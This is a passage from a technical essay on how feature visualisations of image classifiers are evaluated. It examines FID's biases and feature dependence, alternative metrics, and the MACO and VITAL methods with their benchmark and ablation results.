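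Sampling error generally raises FID, because random errors in the estimated averages and covariances make two sets look further apart. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that for N generated images the expected value is approximately

FID_N ≈ FID + K/N,

where K depends on the generator that made the images. Using the same N for every method therefore does not make the comparison fair. Chong and Forsyth trained two image generators with identical architectures, and which of them had the lower FID depended on N. Their remedy is to compute FID at 15 different sample sizes, fit a straight line against 1/N and extend it to 1/N = 0. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) points out that they proved no bound on how many samples this needs.

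Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) measured how large the bias can be in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*. For StyleGAN2, a face generator, FID was 5.30 with 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images, 8.31 with 10,000 of each, and 11.65 with 5,000 of each. A straight line through these values would put the bias at 500 images in the tens, but the line may not hold for so few images, and ImageNet photographs vary more than faces. The methods that Fel and colleagues compare on the same model differ by roughly 5 to 35 points. The bias would distort the ranking of two methods only if they differed in K, and nobody has measured K for feature visualisations.

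The sample is small because the images are slow to make. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) reports that MACO, the method Fel and colleagues introduced, takes 23 to 28 seconds per image, so making 50,000 images one after another would take about two weeks. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) found that FID clearly separated a good generator's images from real ImageNet images only above about 2,000 samples. Feature visualisations differ from photographs much more obviously than those images did, and FIDs in the hundreds leave little doubt about the difference. The small sample matters more when deciding which of two methods produces images closer to photographs. An FID for 500 random photographs, one per class, would show how much of each figure is sampling error.

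### What Inception features measure

Inception v3 was trained to sort images into ImageNet classes, and it computes its logits from the 2,048 features with a single linear layer and a bias term. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues therefore suspected that FID depends mostly on whether two sets of images contain evidence for the same ImageNet classes in the same proportions. ImageNet has no class for human faces. They mapped which parts of generated portraits affected FID most and found these largely outside the face, around objects such as seat belts and bow ties.

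They then tested how far FID could fall without changing the images. They drew 50,000 images from 250,000 made by one generator, choosing the sampling probabilities to minimise FID. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78 for faces and by 72%, from 12.96 to 3.59, for pictures of places. The selected images did not look clearly better. When they recomputed the distance with features from CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, it fell by only 4.3% for faces.

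This weakness is especially relevant to feature visualisation, because its images are optimised to excite units in an ImageNet classifier. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues describe a milder case. Projected FastGAN, a face generator trained with feedback from a network pretrained on ImageNet, had about the same FID as StyleGAN2 but produced visibly more distorted faces. Optimising an image for a class logit targets ImageNet's classes much more directly. If two ImageNet classifiers respond to similar textures, optimising an image for one of them could bring its Inception features closer to those of real images without making it look more like a photograph. How often this happens is unknown. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recommend checking any improvement in FID with features from a network that did not learn ImageNet's classes. They still consider large FIDs a reliable sign of failure and trust FID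 for following a single training run, but they doubt its use for comparing very different methods.

FID also depends on small details of the procedure. The same StyleGAN2 faces have an FID of 5.30 with the TensorFlow copy of Inception v3 and 3.69 with the PyTorch copy, which has different weights. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) describes how common software libraries introduce artefacts when they resize images, which can change the result considerably. Fel and colleagues compute FID on only the central 299 by 299 pixels of each 512 by 512 visualisation, so it ignores about two thirds of the picture.

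### Proposed replacements

The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) keeps the Inception features but drops the Gaussian assumption. It starts from a function k that measures the similarity of two feature vectors, and computes

KID = (average k between two photographs) + (average k between two synthetic images) − 2 × (average k between a photograph and a synthetic image).

If the two sets have the same distribution, all three averages agree in expectation and the result is zero. The estimate is unbiased at any sample size, so *M3-Score* (2026), a study of medical images, describes KID as far more reliable than FID for small sets. By the same reasoning, KID would suit 500 visualisations better. However, its variance is relatively high, and Chong and Forsyth suspected that this was why few people had adopted it. Like FID, it also depends on ImageNet classes. In the selection experiment on faces,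 KID fell by 87.5%, although the optimisation targeted only FID.

CMMD uses the same kind of comparison with CLIP features, which addresses both the Gaussian assumption and the link to ImageNet classes. CLIP was trained mostly on natural images, so *M3-Score* questions its use on medical scans. The same doubt presumably applies to feature visualisations, which are also far from natural images. *APEX* (2026) describes an alternative that uses no trained network, the Fréchet Wavelet Distance. It compares the strength of patterns at different scales and positions, but still treats those strengths as Gaussian.

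Berthet and colleagues propose MIND, which compares photographs and synthetic images along one direction at a time in the 2,048-dimensional feature space. It projects every feature vector onto a random direction, so each image becomes a single number. It then sorts the numbers for each set and averages the squared difference between entries of the same rank. It repeats this for 100 to 1,000 directions and averages the results. MIND doesn't use a covariance matrix, and two sets with the same averages and covariances can still score above zero. In their tests on a generator of ImageNet images, MIND worked as well with 5,000 samples as FID did with 50,000, and it was still informative with 1,000 or 2,000. Feature visualisation can feasibly produce sets of these sizes.

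FID is nevertheless still the dominant benchmark for image generation, according to *CADMA* (November 2026). *CADMA* adds that both FID and CMMD merge the quality of individual images and the variety of the set into one number. Other measures separate the two. *TRIG* (2026) lists precision and density for the quality of individual images, and recall and coverage for variety. In the one-feature example, precision would be high and recall low. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) keeps the existing distance and divides it into exact shares for separate directions in feature space, so a researcher can see which features account for a bad value. For visualisations, this could show whether a high FID comes from excess texture or from missing variety.

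### One method with FIDs from 1.80 to 2,318.90

Fel and colleagues report FIDs of 231, 242 and 313 for MACO on three models. Two years later, Görgün and colleagues applied MACO to five models and reported FIDs from 1.80 for DenseNet121, a convolutional network, to 2,318.90 for ViT-L-32, a large vision transformer. Taken literally, these values would mean that MACO's images for DenseNet121 are more realistic than the output of the best face generators, and that its images for ViT-L-32 are a complete failure.

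Most of this is due to the features used to compute FID. Fel and colleagues used Inception v3 for every model. The main text of *VITAL* says its FIDs use features from the penultimate layer of ResNet50, another ImageNet classifier. But the appendix lists FIDs in two columns, "RN50" and "Arch.", and the values in the main text match the "Arch." column. "Arch." evidently stands for the architecture under study, so each value in the main text uses features from the model whose units the images visualise. The two columns agree only for ResNet50, which fits this reading.

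| Model visualised | MACO, model's own features | Fourier, model's own features | MACO, ResNet50 features | Fourier, ResNet50 features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50 | 360.74 | 422.44 | 360.74 | 422.44 |
| ConvNeXt | 62.55 | 59.60 | 369.64 | 453.91 |
| DenseNet121 | 1.80 | 1.63 | 418.60 | 409.89 |
| ViT-L-16 | 946.96 | 990.51 | 371.54 | 447.56 |
| ViT-L-32 | 2,318.90 | 1,983.09 | 280.77 | 331.86 |

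Doubling every feature of a network quadruples FID, even if the images stay the same. Scale alone could therefore explain why ViT-L-32 has an FID of 2,318.90 and DenseNet121 has 1.80, if ViT-L-32's features were about 36 times as large. When ResNet50 features are used throughout, MACO's values lie between 281 and 419 and the order reverses, with ViT-L-32 lowest and DenseNet121 highest.

The choice of features can also change which method scores better. For ConvNeXt and ViT-L-32, the Fourier method of Olah and colleagues has a lower FID than MACO on the model's own features but a higher FID on ResNet50's features. FID on the model's own features measures how similarly that model represents the visualisations and photographs. It does not measure how realistic the visualisations would look to people or other models, and its values are not comparable across models.

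Even with ResNet50 features, the values do not exactly match those of Fel and colleagues, and there is no reason to expect them to. Görgün and colleagues used images of 224 by 224 pixels and three random starts for each of the 1,000 classes. When they ran MACO on ResNet50 at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, its FID rose from 360.74 to 494.57, although they found the larger images easier to read.

### Companion measures

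A distance in feature space is a poor measure of whether an image shows the right thing, so both teams added other measures. The simplest is the share of visualisations that the model under study assigns to the intended class. An image can have a high logit for that class and still be assigned to another, as the hartebeest and the impala illustrated. DenseNet121 recognised only 9.2% of its MACO images, which had an FID of 1.80.

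Fel and colleagues measure transferability by giving the visualisations to six other ImageNet classifiers and recording how often each one predicts the intended class. The other classifiers should usually misclassify an image that depends on a quirk of one network. If they classify it correctly, the image contains features that several networks use. People may still not recognise it, because networks trained on the same photographs can share the same quirks.

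Görgün and colleagues test the visualisations with CLIP, a model that never learned ImageNet's labels as such. They insert each class name into 80 sentence templates, such as "a photo of a …", and average CLIP's representations of the sentences. They then check which class average is most similar to CLIP's representation of the visualisation. Real photographs provide a useful ceiling, with the right class ranked first for 65% to 71% of them and in the top five for 89% to 93%. Of the five sets of MACO images, CLIP recognises the one for ViT-L-32 most often, at 17.5%. This agrees with the FIDs on ResNet50 features but not with those on each model's own features.

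These tests need a class name, which neurons in the middle of a network don't have. For such neurons, Görgün and colleagues compare each neuron's responses to visualisations with its responses to the 50 photographs that excite it most. One measure, AUC, is the chance that a random visualisation excites the neuron more than a random one of these photographs. The other, the mean activation difference, is how much more the visualisations excite it on average. Both measure only activation, so a high value is not evidence of realism.

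Neither team reports a no-reference quality score, which estimates how good a single image looks without comparing it to any particular photograph, often with a model fitted to people's ratings. Such a score could detect noise or blur in a visualisation, but even a clean image may show no recognisable object.

A faithful visualisation may score poorly on several of these measures. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies mainly by the snow around them. An accurate picture for its "husky" logit would be mostly snow, so it would be far from typical husky photographs in feature space, and CLIP would probably not label it a husky. A picture of a dog would score better on plausibility and recognition but hide the flaw the researcher needed to find. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that visualisations may have to depart from natural image statistics to reveal such shortcuts, and would then score worse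 on their benchmark.

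## Fixing the frequency content of the image: the MACO experiments

Fel and colleagues introduced their scores to compare their new method, Magnitude Constrained Optimization (MACO), with older ones. MACO gives every image the frequency content of an average photograph and optimises only how that content is arranged. One small table in their tests reports both activation and realism as they remove parts of the method. In December 2025, *Back to the Baseline*, a study of image-based explanations, still described MACO as probably the latest feature visualisation method that does not use a separate generative model.

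### Too much fine detail in images for a transformer

MACO started from a comparison of frequency spectra. Fel and colleagues used the Fourier method of Olah and colleagues to make 10 images for each of the 1,000 logits of a ViT, a vision transformer that cuts an image into square patches and relates them to one another. They averaged the strength of each frequency over these images, and did the same for the ImageNet training photographs. The optimised images had far more energy in the high frequencies. This surplus did not appear with LeNet, an early network for reading handwritten digits, or with VGG, a convolutional network from 2014.

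The Fourier method favours low frequencies but does not exclude high ones. Fel and colleagues suggest that in very deep models this preference is too weak, and high frequencies eventually appear however many random transformations are added. Depth is only one possible explanation, though, because a ViT differs from VGG in many other ways, and cutting the image into patches could by itself encourage fine, regular patterns. The published evidence is also only a pair of images for one transformer, with no measurement of the excess high frequencies. It still casts doubt on Zhu and Cangelosi's view that the Fourier form itself suppresses noise.

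### Magnitude and phase

Each wave in the Fourier description of an image has a strength, or magnitude, and a position, or phase. The magnitude r sets how much light and dark differ along the wave, and the phase φ sets where the crests lie. One complex number holds both:

z = r exp(iφ) = r cos φ + i r sin φ.

For example, the Fourier coefficient z = 3 + 4i has a magnitude of 5 and a phase of about 53 degrees. The older Fourier method adjusts the 3 and the 4 separately, so it can shift the wave and strengthen it without limit. MACO adjusts only the phase, so it can change the coefficient to 5, 5i or −4 + 3i, but not to 50, because the magnitude stays at 5.

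Phases carry most of the information about where things are. A photograph has a sharp edge where many waves, broad and fine, change from dark to light at the same place. Shuffling the phases while keeping every magnitude turns the edge into a cloudy texture with the same frequency content.

Fel and colleagues justify their choice by citing five studies of human vision, which they take to show that people recognise objects by phase and not by magnitude. The evidence may be more mixed, since the title of one of these studies, by Guyader and colleagues (2004), calls rapid scene categorisation "an amplitude-based process", and amplitude is another word for magnitude.

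*The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models* (2024) describes a more direct test on networks. The experiment mixed the phases of 5,000 ImageNet images and measured how well various models still classified them. Better models relied more on phase, and transformers generally relied on it more than convolutional networks did. Transformers are therefore a favourable case for MACO, which can still change the phase, the part of the image they depend on most.

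### How MACO makes an image

The program first computes the average magnitude of each frequency over a large set of photographs,

r = average of |F(x)| over photographs x,

where F is the Fourier transform. It needs to do this only once. It then draws a random phase between −π and π for every wave and repeats four steps 256 times:

1. Build the image F⁻¹(r exp(iφ)).
2. Take a random crop, on average a quarter of the image, resize it to fit the network, and add random noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel value.
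3. Run the result through the network and compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the phases.
4. Move the phases along that gradient.

The researcher no longer has to choose a penalty weight λ or a set of frequency weights, and the program adjusts half as many numbers as in the older Fourier method. DEEL-AI's *Modern Feature Visualization (MaCo)*, the documentation for the public code, gives the same default of 256 steps, with 32 crops and slightly weaker noise of 0.08. The code also puts pixel values into a fixed range, by default from −1 to 1. If it clips or squashes them to do this, the spectrum of the finished image will differ a little from r.

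MACO also produces a transparency mask. At every step, the program already computes the gradient for each pixel to get the gradient for the phases. It adds up the sizes of these pixel gradients over the steps and makes the areas with small totals transparent. MACO probably needs such a mask more than other methods do, because every image must contain the full amount of every frequency. Even if the unit responds only to one small object, the energy not used for that object must appear elsewhere in the image.

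Fel and colleagues also used MACO with objectives other than logits. They applied it to channels inside FlexiViT, a transformer that works with patches of several sizes. On a ResNet50, they used it to visualise "concepts", which are directions in a layer's activations that another algorithm had found.

### What a natural spectrum rules out

In the example with one coarse and one fine pattern, the typical sizes in photographs were 10 and 0.1. Each pattern has only one coordinate, so a plus or minus sign takes the place of a phase. If we fix the sizes at 10 and 0.1 and let the program choose the signs, it returns (10, 0.1). The activation is 10.1, and the image's log-probability is ½(1 + 1) = 1 nat below the maximum. Gradient ascent on the raw coordinates went to (5, 5), which is 1,250 nats below the maximum. MACO cannot reach that image because it keeps the sizes fixed.

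If the frequencies of photographs followed a Gaussian model, varying independently with evenly distributed phases, the log density of an image would depend only on its magnitudes. MACO fixes these at their average values, so every MACO image would have the same density, however strongly it excited the unit. The image would also have nearly the norm of a typical sample, unlike the mode of the tilted distribution, which lies close to the average image. It would be slightly too faint, with π/4, or about 79%, of the usual energy, because the square of an average magnitude is less than the average squared magnitude.

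Under the Gaussian model, raising the activation of a MACO image does not lower its probability density. Any remaining loss of realism must come from relations between waves that the model leaves out, such as the alignments that form edges.

This loss can still be large, because the constraint limits the activation surprisingly little. Suppose a linear unit responds to n waves, and wave k adds at most c_k to the activation, when its phase has the ideal value θ_k. The activation, measured from its average, is

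a = Σ_k c_k cos(φ_k − θ_k).

With random phases, most of the terms cancel, and the activation's standard deviation is √(Σ_k c_k²/2). With ideal phases, the activation is Σ_k c_k. If all the c_k are equal, this maximum is √(2n) standard deviations for n waves. A grey image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 25,000 waves, so the program could raise the activation about 224 standard deviations above its average by changing only the phases. A unit that responds to only eight waves would reach at most 4 standard deviations. An image with a natural spectrum can therefore still produce a far stronger response than any photograph does.

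### The benchmark on three networks

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier method and with optimisation of the raw pixels on three classifiers: FlexiViT, a ViT and the deep convolutional network ResNetV2. Both older methods used a standard set of ten random transformations. The transferability figures below are averages over the six other classifiers, and the benchmark includes none for the pixel method.

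| Network | Method | Plausibility (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | Transferability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FlexiViT | MACO | 1,473 | 230.68 | 81% |
| FlexiViT | Fourier | 1,815 | 250.25 | 40% |
| FlexiViT | Pixels | 1,866 | 247.12 | – |
| ViT | MACO | 1,097 | 241.68 | 64% |
| ViT | Fourier | 1,817 | 257.81 | 40% |
| ViT | Pixels | 1,920 | 268.59 | – |
| ResNetV2 | MACO | 1,248 | 312.66 | 91% |
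| ResNetV2 | Fourier | 1,837 | 318.15 | 38% |
| ResNetV2 | Pixels | 1,933 | 346.41 | – |

MACO scores best in every comparison, but the margins vary widely. Its plausibility scores are 19% to 40% lower than the Fourier method's, while its FIDs are only 2% to 8% lower. On ResNetV2 its lead in FID is 5.5 points, which is not much for sets of 500 images. Yet transferability rises most on this network, from 38% to 91%. The six other classifiers are all convolutional networks, like ResNetV2, so they may respond to images more as it does than as a transformer does.

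MACO differs from the Fourier method in its crops and noise as well as its fixed magnitudes, so we can't tell from the benchmark table which of these made the difference. Two years later, Görgün and colleagues gave the Fourier method the same settings as MACO, except that the magnitudes were free to change. When computed with ResNet50's features, the FIDs given earlier are lower with fixed magnitudes on four of the five networks. CLIP recognised the images with fixed magnitudes more often on all five. So fixing the magnitudes does seem to help when the crops and noise stay the same.

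Other results from Görgün and colleagues are hard to reconcile with the high transferability scores. ResNet50 assigned only 29.43% of its own MACO images to the intended class, whereas each of the six classifiers in the earlier benchmark recognised between 82% and 97% of the images made for ResNetV2. In one case, ResNet50 gave a MACO image of a Maltese dog a 41% probability of being a silky terrier and a 20% probability of being a coral reef. Their use of smaller images probably does not explain the difference, because the share fell to 2.10% at 1,024 pixels square. ResNet50 and ResNetV2 are related but not identical, and the implementations may differ in a way that affects the results.

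### The ablation

Fel and colleagues ran an ablation on FlexiViT, removing parts of MACO one after another to find out what each contributes. They recorded the logit and the two measures of realism. The removals accumulate, so the version without noise also lacks the crops and the mask.

| Version | Logit | Plausibility | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MACO, complete | 5.12 | 571.68 | 211.0 |
| without transparency mask | 5.05 | 617.9 | 208.1 |
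| also without crops | 8.18 | 680.1 | 299.2 |
| also without noise | 11.7 | 707.3 | 324.5 |
| Fourier, with transformations | 3.22 | 673.3 | 259.0 |
| Fourier, without transformations | 12.4 | 735.9 | 312.5 |

Within each method, images that produce a stronger response are less realistic. Removing MACO's crops and noise more than doubles the logit, from 5.05 to 11.7, and raises FID from 208.1 to 324.5. Removing the Fourier method's transformations almost quadruples the logit and raises FID by 53.5. Fel and colleagues call the trade-off inherent and conclude that plausible images do not necessarily maximise the logit.

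The amount of realism lost per unit of activation gained varies a great deal, however. Removing the crops adds 3.1 to the logit and 91 points to FID, or about 29 points of FID per unit of logit. Removing the noise as well adds slightly more to the logit, 3.5, but only 25 points to FID, or about 7 per unit. Crops therefore improve realism much more than noise does for each unit of activation lost.

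Some of the change in the logit may be unrelated to realism. With crops, the program maximises the average logit over enlarged pieces of the image. The table probably gives the logit of the whole image. If so, removing the crops makes the program maximise the quantity in the table directly, which would probably be enough to raise it.

Complete MACO does better than the Fourier method with transformations on all three measures. Its logit is 59% higher, and its images are closer to photographs both individually and as a set. This would be impossible if activation and realism lay on a single fixed curve, where more of one always meant less of the other. The Fourier images were less realistic than their modest logit of 3.22 required, as we would expect from the model with two directions.

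It is less clear that fixing the magnitudes helps, because the ablation has no version that keeps the crops and noise but frees the magnitudes. The closest comparison is between the stripped versions of the two methods, where MACO has the better plausibility score (707.3 against 735.9) but a worse FID (324.5 against 312.5) and a 6% lower logit. So the constraint alone hardly reduces the activation, but it doesn't make the images natural either. Both results would be expected if the program can get most of its response by aligning phases.

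MACO's advantage appears only with the crops and noise. These may prevent the unnatural alignments that fixed magnitudes still allow. Alternatively, the Fourier method's ten transformations may be inefficient, since they reduce its logit by 74%, while the crops and noise reduce MACO's by 57%. Görgün and colleagues used the same crops and noise for both methods, and their results suggest that the magnitudes play some role. But they used other networks and did not publish logits.

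### How far the numbers can be trusted

The ablation covers one network and has no error bars. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis, reprints it without adding any.

Two of the versions also appear in the benchmark, which gives a rough idea of the unreported error. MACO's FID on FlexiViT is 230.68 in the benchmark and 211.0 in the ablation. This difference of 19.7 points is as large as MACO's 19.6-point lead over the Fourier method in the benchmark. The Fourier method's FID changed in the opposite direction, from 250.25 to 259.0. The plausibility scores can't be compared this way because, as mentioned earlier, they are on different scales in the two tables. MACO is ahead in both tables, so I would trust the ranking, but not a difference of a few points.

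Fel and colleagues conclude that the transparency mask has no significant effect on any score, but plausibility worsened by 46 points when they removed it and by only 27 when they removed the noise. If a 46-point difference can be due to chance, so can the 27-point difference. If it isn't due to chance, the mask does change how the network represents the image, which would make sense because it hides part of the picture.

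The table also mistakenly prints the two large increases in MACO's FID with minus signs, and its caption calls the logit a "softmax value", although a softmax value is a probability and cannot be 11.7.

More seriously, the table gives no logit for photographs. If FlexiViT's logit for a typical photograph of the right class were 9, complete MACO, at 5.12, would produce images that excite the class less than ordinary photographs do, and only the version without noise would exceed them. The realistic images would then not really be examples of strong activation, and the ablation would provide little evidence about whether an image can excite the class more than photographs do and still look like a photograph. If the typical logit were 3, every version would exceed it.

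Görgün and colleagues used photographs as a baseline for 90 neurons inside ResNet50. On average, a MACO image excited the neuron more than a photograph picked at random from the neuron's top 50 in about 26% of comparisons. For the Fourier method with the same crops and noise, the figure was 31%. Fixing the magnitudes therefore seems to have reduced activation somewhat here. The top 50 photographs from such a large collection are a demanding standard, but an image that excites the neuron less than they do is not the strongest possible stimulus for it.

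### Features that need an unnatural spectrum

Fel and colleagues' realism scores measure how close the images are to photographs. They tested separately, with 174 people, whether anyone learns something from the images. They also caution that an image revealing a shortcut may have to look unnatural and so score worse. This caveat applies to the frequency spectrum in particular.

MACO's difficulty goes beyond the score, because it can only produce images with the average spectrum of ImageNet photographs. A classifier might recognise a class by a fine wire mesh that happens to appear in most of the class's training photographs. A mesh across the whole picture needs a lot of energy at a few high frequencies, but MACO gives each of them only as much as the average ImageNet photograph has. It could show the mesh faintly everywhere, or use the energy of neighbouring frequencies to show it clearly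 in a small patch, and a researcher could easily overlook either. The same average applies to every class, so an image for "honeycomb" gets no more fine detail than one for "airliner".

Images made under this constraint can still show some peculiarities of a network. The MACO images for a ViT contained phantom objects, which Fel and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model is not very sensitive to hue. They attribute this to the altered copies of photographs on which such models are usually trained. Cues of that kind can appear with the magnitudes fixed. For a cue like the mesh, one could make a second image with the same crops and noise but free magnitudes, and look for patterns that appear only there. Each such pattern could be a real cue or the high-frequency noise that MACO was meant to remove, and one would have to test it on photographs to find out.

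## Matching real activations instead of maximising: the VITAL experiments

MACO restricts the frequencies in an image but still maximises the unit's activation. VITAL, which Görgün and colleagues presented in 2025, drops the maximisation. It also starts from noise, but changes the image until the network's activations have the same distribution as they do for a set of photographs. VITAL's images score far better than MACO's on realism and recognition. But they take much of their content from the photographs, so it is harder to tell what they show about the network.

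### Matching activations by rank

Each channel in a convolutional layer has one activation for every position in the image. VITAL compares a channel's activations on the synthetic image with its activations on the reference photographs, ignoring where in the image they occur. A pattern repeated all over the synthetic image gives some channel too many high activations, which raises the loss.

Suppose a channel has only four positions, with activations (3, 0, 9, 1) on the synthetic image. On two reference photographs, it has activations (2, 5, 0, 1) and (6, 0, 1, 5). The program does the following:

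1. It sorts the values for each photograph, which gives (0, 1, 2, 5) and (0, 1, 5, 6).
2. It averages them rank by rank, which gives (0, 1, 3.5, 5.5).
3. It gives each position in the synthetic image the target with the same rank. The 9 is the highest value there, so its target is 5.5. The full list of targets is (3.5, 0, 5.5, 1).
4. It averages the squared differences, (0.25 + 0 + 12.25 + 0)/4 = 3.125.

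Gradient descent on this loss mostly lowers the 9. The program sums the loss over all channels in about five layers, adds small L2 and total-variation penalties, and shifts the image at random before each step. The loss has no λ to balance activation against realism, but each layer needs a weight, which varies between networks. In DenseNet121, the last block has 100 times the weight of the others, while in ViT-L-32 it has a tenth of their weight.

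The loss comes from style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another. Earlier methods matched only the mean and standard deviation of each channel. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Exact Feature Distribution Matching for Arbitrary Style Transfer and Domain Generalization*, introduced sorting to match the whole distribution. *In the light of feature distributions* (Kalischek, Wegner and Schindler, 2021) describes the field's basic idea as treating style as a distribution of features. The loss's origin in style transfer may be why VITAL's images look painted. Görgün and colleagues compare some of them to Édouard Manet's work.

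It may also explain the method's typical failures. In the example, the activations (5.5, 0, 3.5, 1) would also have a loss of zero, because swapping two positions doesn't change the loss. Channels in deeper layers respond to larger arrangements, so matching them restricts the layout somewhat. When Görgün and colleagues matched only the early layers of ResNet50, they got mainly colours and textures. Adding deeper layers produced shapes but also more high-frequency noise. Even with all the layers, a generated image of a Persian cat had an unrealistic structure, and people found the images of an ambulance and a vacuum cleaner hard to interpret. In a conference talk, Görgün and colleagues said that the images sometimes lack spatial coherence, particularly for non-rigid objects.

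### What the reference photographs determine

The references for a class are 50 random training photographs of that class. For a unit inside the network, the program cuts the training photographs into patches, enlarges the patches and keeps the 50 that excite the unit most, with at most one per photograph.

Matching by rank has a useful property. The two photographs in the example have average activations of 2 and 3, and the targets have an average of 2.5. ResNet50 computes its logits by averaging each channel of the last block over all positions and then applying a linear layer. If the last block matched perfectly, every logit on the synthetic image would therefore equal its average over the 50 references:

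a_i(x) = (1/50) Σ_j a_i(x_j), for every class i.

The probabilities are consistent with this. ResNet50 gives VITAL's tiger image a probability of 86.09% for "tiger" and 13.82% for "tiger cat", compared with 86.25% and 13.63% for ImageNet photographs.

A VITAL image for a class excites that class's logit about as much as an average photograph of the class does. Its realism comes partly from giving up the extra activation that other methods are designed to produce.

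The class's weights in the final layer also do not affect the image. If someone swapped the weights for "agaric" (a mushroom) and "ambulance", the program would still draw a mushroom from the agaric photographs, even though the "agaric" logit now responded to ambulances. The picture shows how the earlier layers represent photographs of agarics. Zhou and colleagues list VITAL under activation maximisation, but that description does not fit its class images.

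Averaging can also produce targets that no photograph has. If a channel for wheels has activations (0, 0, 8, 8) on half of the photographs and (0, 0, 0, 0) on the other half, the target is (0, 0, 4, 4), a weak response to wheels. One remedy is to group similar references first and make one image per group. Görgün and colleagues did this for three classes and for channels that respond to several unrelated things. One channel of ResNet50 responds to both burritos and the bodies of dogs. MACO makes one image for this channel, while VITAL can make one for burritos and another for dogs' bodies.

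### Results on five networks

The table gives the share of images that the network under study assigns to the intended class, the FID computed with ResNet50's features, and the share of images for which CLIP ranks the intended class first.

| Network | Accuracy, MACO | Accuracy, VITAL | FID, MACO | FID, VITAL | CLIP, MACO | CLIP, VITAL | CLIP, photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
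| ResNet50 | 29.43% | 99.90% | 360.74 | 58.79 | 12.87% | 66.62% | 69.11% |
| ConvNeXt | 66.07% | 99.97% | 369.64 | 88.63 | 7.20% | 63.53% | 65.66% |
| DenseNet121 | 9.20% | 99.93% | 418.60 | 79.40 | 9.33% | 58.70% | 70.64% |
| ViT-L-16 | 44.33% | 99.80% | 371.54 | 128.02 | 3.93% | 68.17% | 64.78% |
| ViT-L-32 | 24.87% | 89.60% | 280.77 | 174.31 | 17.53% | 55.97% | 65.83% |

MACO's accuracy is probably low because, as with the hartebeest and the impala, raising one logit can also raise another, sometimes by more. Suppose a network has two features and no bias terms, the target class has weights (1, 0), and another class has weights (1.2, 0.9). Raising the first feature by 1 adds 1 to the target logit and 1.2 to the other, so the steepest way to increase the target logit gives the wrong class the higher logit. For MACO's tiger image, ResNet50 still ranks "tiger" first, at 57.52%, but "apiary"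 is second at 16.16%. MACO's use of crops may also lower its accuracy, because the test uses the whole image.

Methods whose objective includes the other logits don't have this problem. Plug-In Inversion, an older method of this kind, reaches 100% accuracy on ConvNeXt, but CLIP recognises only 1.97% of its images, and their FID is 405.50. High accuracy on the network under study is therefore easy to get and is weak evidence that a person or another network would recognise the image. VITAL is accurate for a different reason. If an image's logits are close to the average logits of 50 photographs of the class, the right class will nearly always have the highest logit.

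### DeepInversion and the meaning of a low FID

DeepInversion, which Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, developed to produce training images without access to the original data, also matches activation statistics. It uses the batch normalisation layers of a network, which store the mean and variance of each channel over the training images. The program optimises a whole batch of images at once. It rewards each image for being classified correctly and penalises the batch for departing from the stored values:

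Σ_l ‖μ_l(batch) − μ_l(stored)‖ + Σ_l ‖σ²_l(batch) − σ²_l(stored)‖,

where l runs over the layers. It needs no photographs, but it doesn't work on networks without batch normalisation, such as the vision transformers.

On ResNet50, DeepInversion has a better FID than VITAL, 35.76 against 58.79, but CLIP recognises only 29.90% of its images, compared with 66.62% of VITAL's. Görgün and colleagues plotted images of five dog breeds on a map of ResNet50's features. DeepInversion's images were among the photographs of the right breed, although it was hard to see a dog in them.

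One likely reason is that DeepInversion constrains the batch rather than each image. If one image has too much of some texture and another has too little, the errors cancel in the batch mean. FID also describes a whole set of images, so it can miss the same errors. VITAL compares each image with its references separately.

DeepInversion's results depend heavily on batch size. With a batch of one, a single image has to match statistics gathered from all 1,000 classes, and CLIP's recognition rate falls to 4.73%. Görgün and colleagues used batches of 64, whereas Yin and colleagues had used 1,216, so the comparison may understate what DeepInversion can do. In the original tests, four other ImageNet networks classified between 80.1% and 94.4% of its images correctly. CLIP's rate of 29.90% is much lower, perhaps because the original batches were larger, or because networks trained on ImageNet rely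 on similar cues.

DeepInversion's lead in FID also depends on which network supplies the features. For images made from DenseNet121, DeepInversion has the better FID on DenseNet121's own features (0.20 against VITAL's 0.27), but VITAL has the better FID on ResNet50's features (79.40 against 93.26). Matching a network's statistics may improve FID most when the same network supplies the features.

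### Scoring a method on what it optimises

The same circularity affects VITAL. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that FID is aligned with their objective. The overlap is especially close for ResNet50, because their FID uses the channel averages of the last block, which VITAL matches. If the match were perfect, the mean term of FID would be near zero by construction, and most of the remaining distance would come from missing variety within each class.

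An experiment with different numbers of references supports this reading.

| References per class | FID | CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 40.30 | 57.60% |
| 10 | 48.94 | 62.37% |
| 20 | 54.45 | 62.90% |
| 50 | 58.79 | 66.62% |
| 100 | 59.28 | 65.67% |

Averaging more photographs removes more of their individual differences, so the synthetic images vary less and FID gets worse. In the earlier example of a feature that varies equally between and within classes, FID would rise by 61% from 5 to 50 photographs and by another 2.5% from 50 to 100. The measured increases are 46% and 1%. Recognition mostly improves over the same range, so choosing the setting with the lowest FID would have given the least recognisable images.

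Circularity cannot explain all of VITAL's advantage, though. For the other four networks, FID used features from ResNet50, not from the network whose activations VITAL matched, and VITAL still did much better than MACO. CLIP is independent of all five networks.

The reference photographs are a more serious problem for the comparison. MACO uses only the average spectrum of photographs, while VITAL uses 50 pictures of the class it is supposed to draw. A program that returned one of these pictures without using the network would do very well on all three measures but show nothing about the network. CLIP recognises VITAL's images for ViT-L-16 more often than it recognises real photographs, so CLIP's recognition rate does not measure realism. Images averaged from 50 photographs may be easier to recognise because they contain less that distracts from the class.

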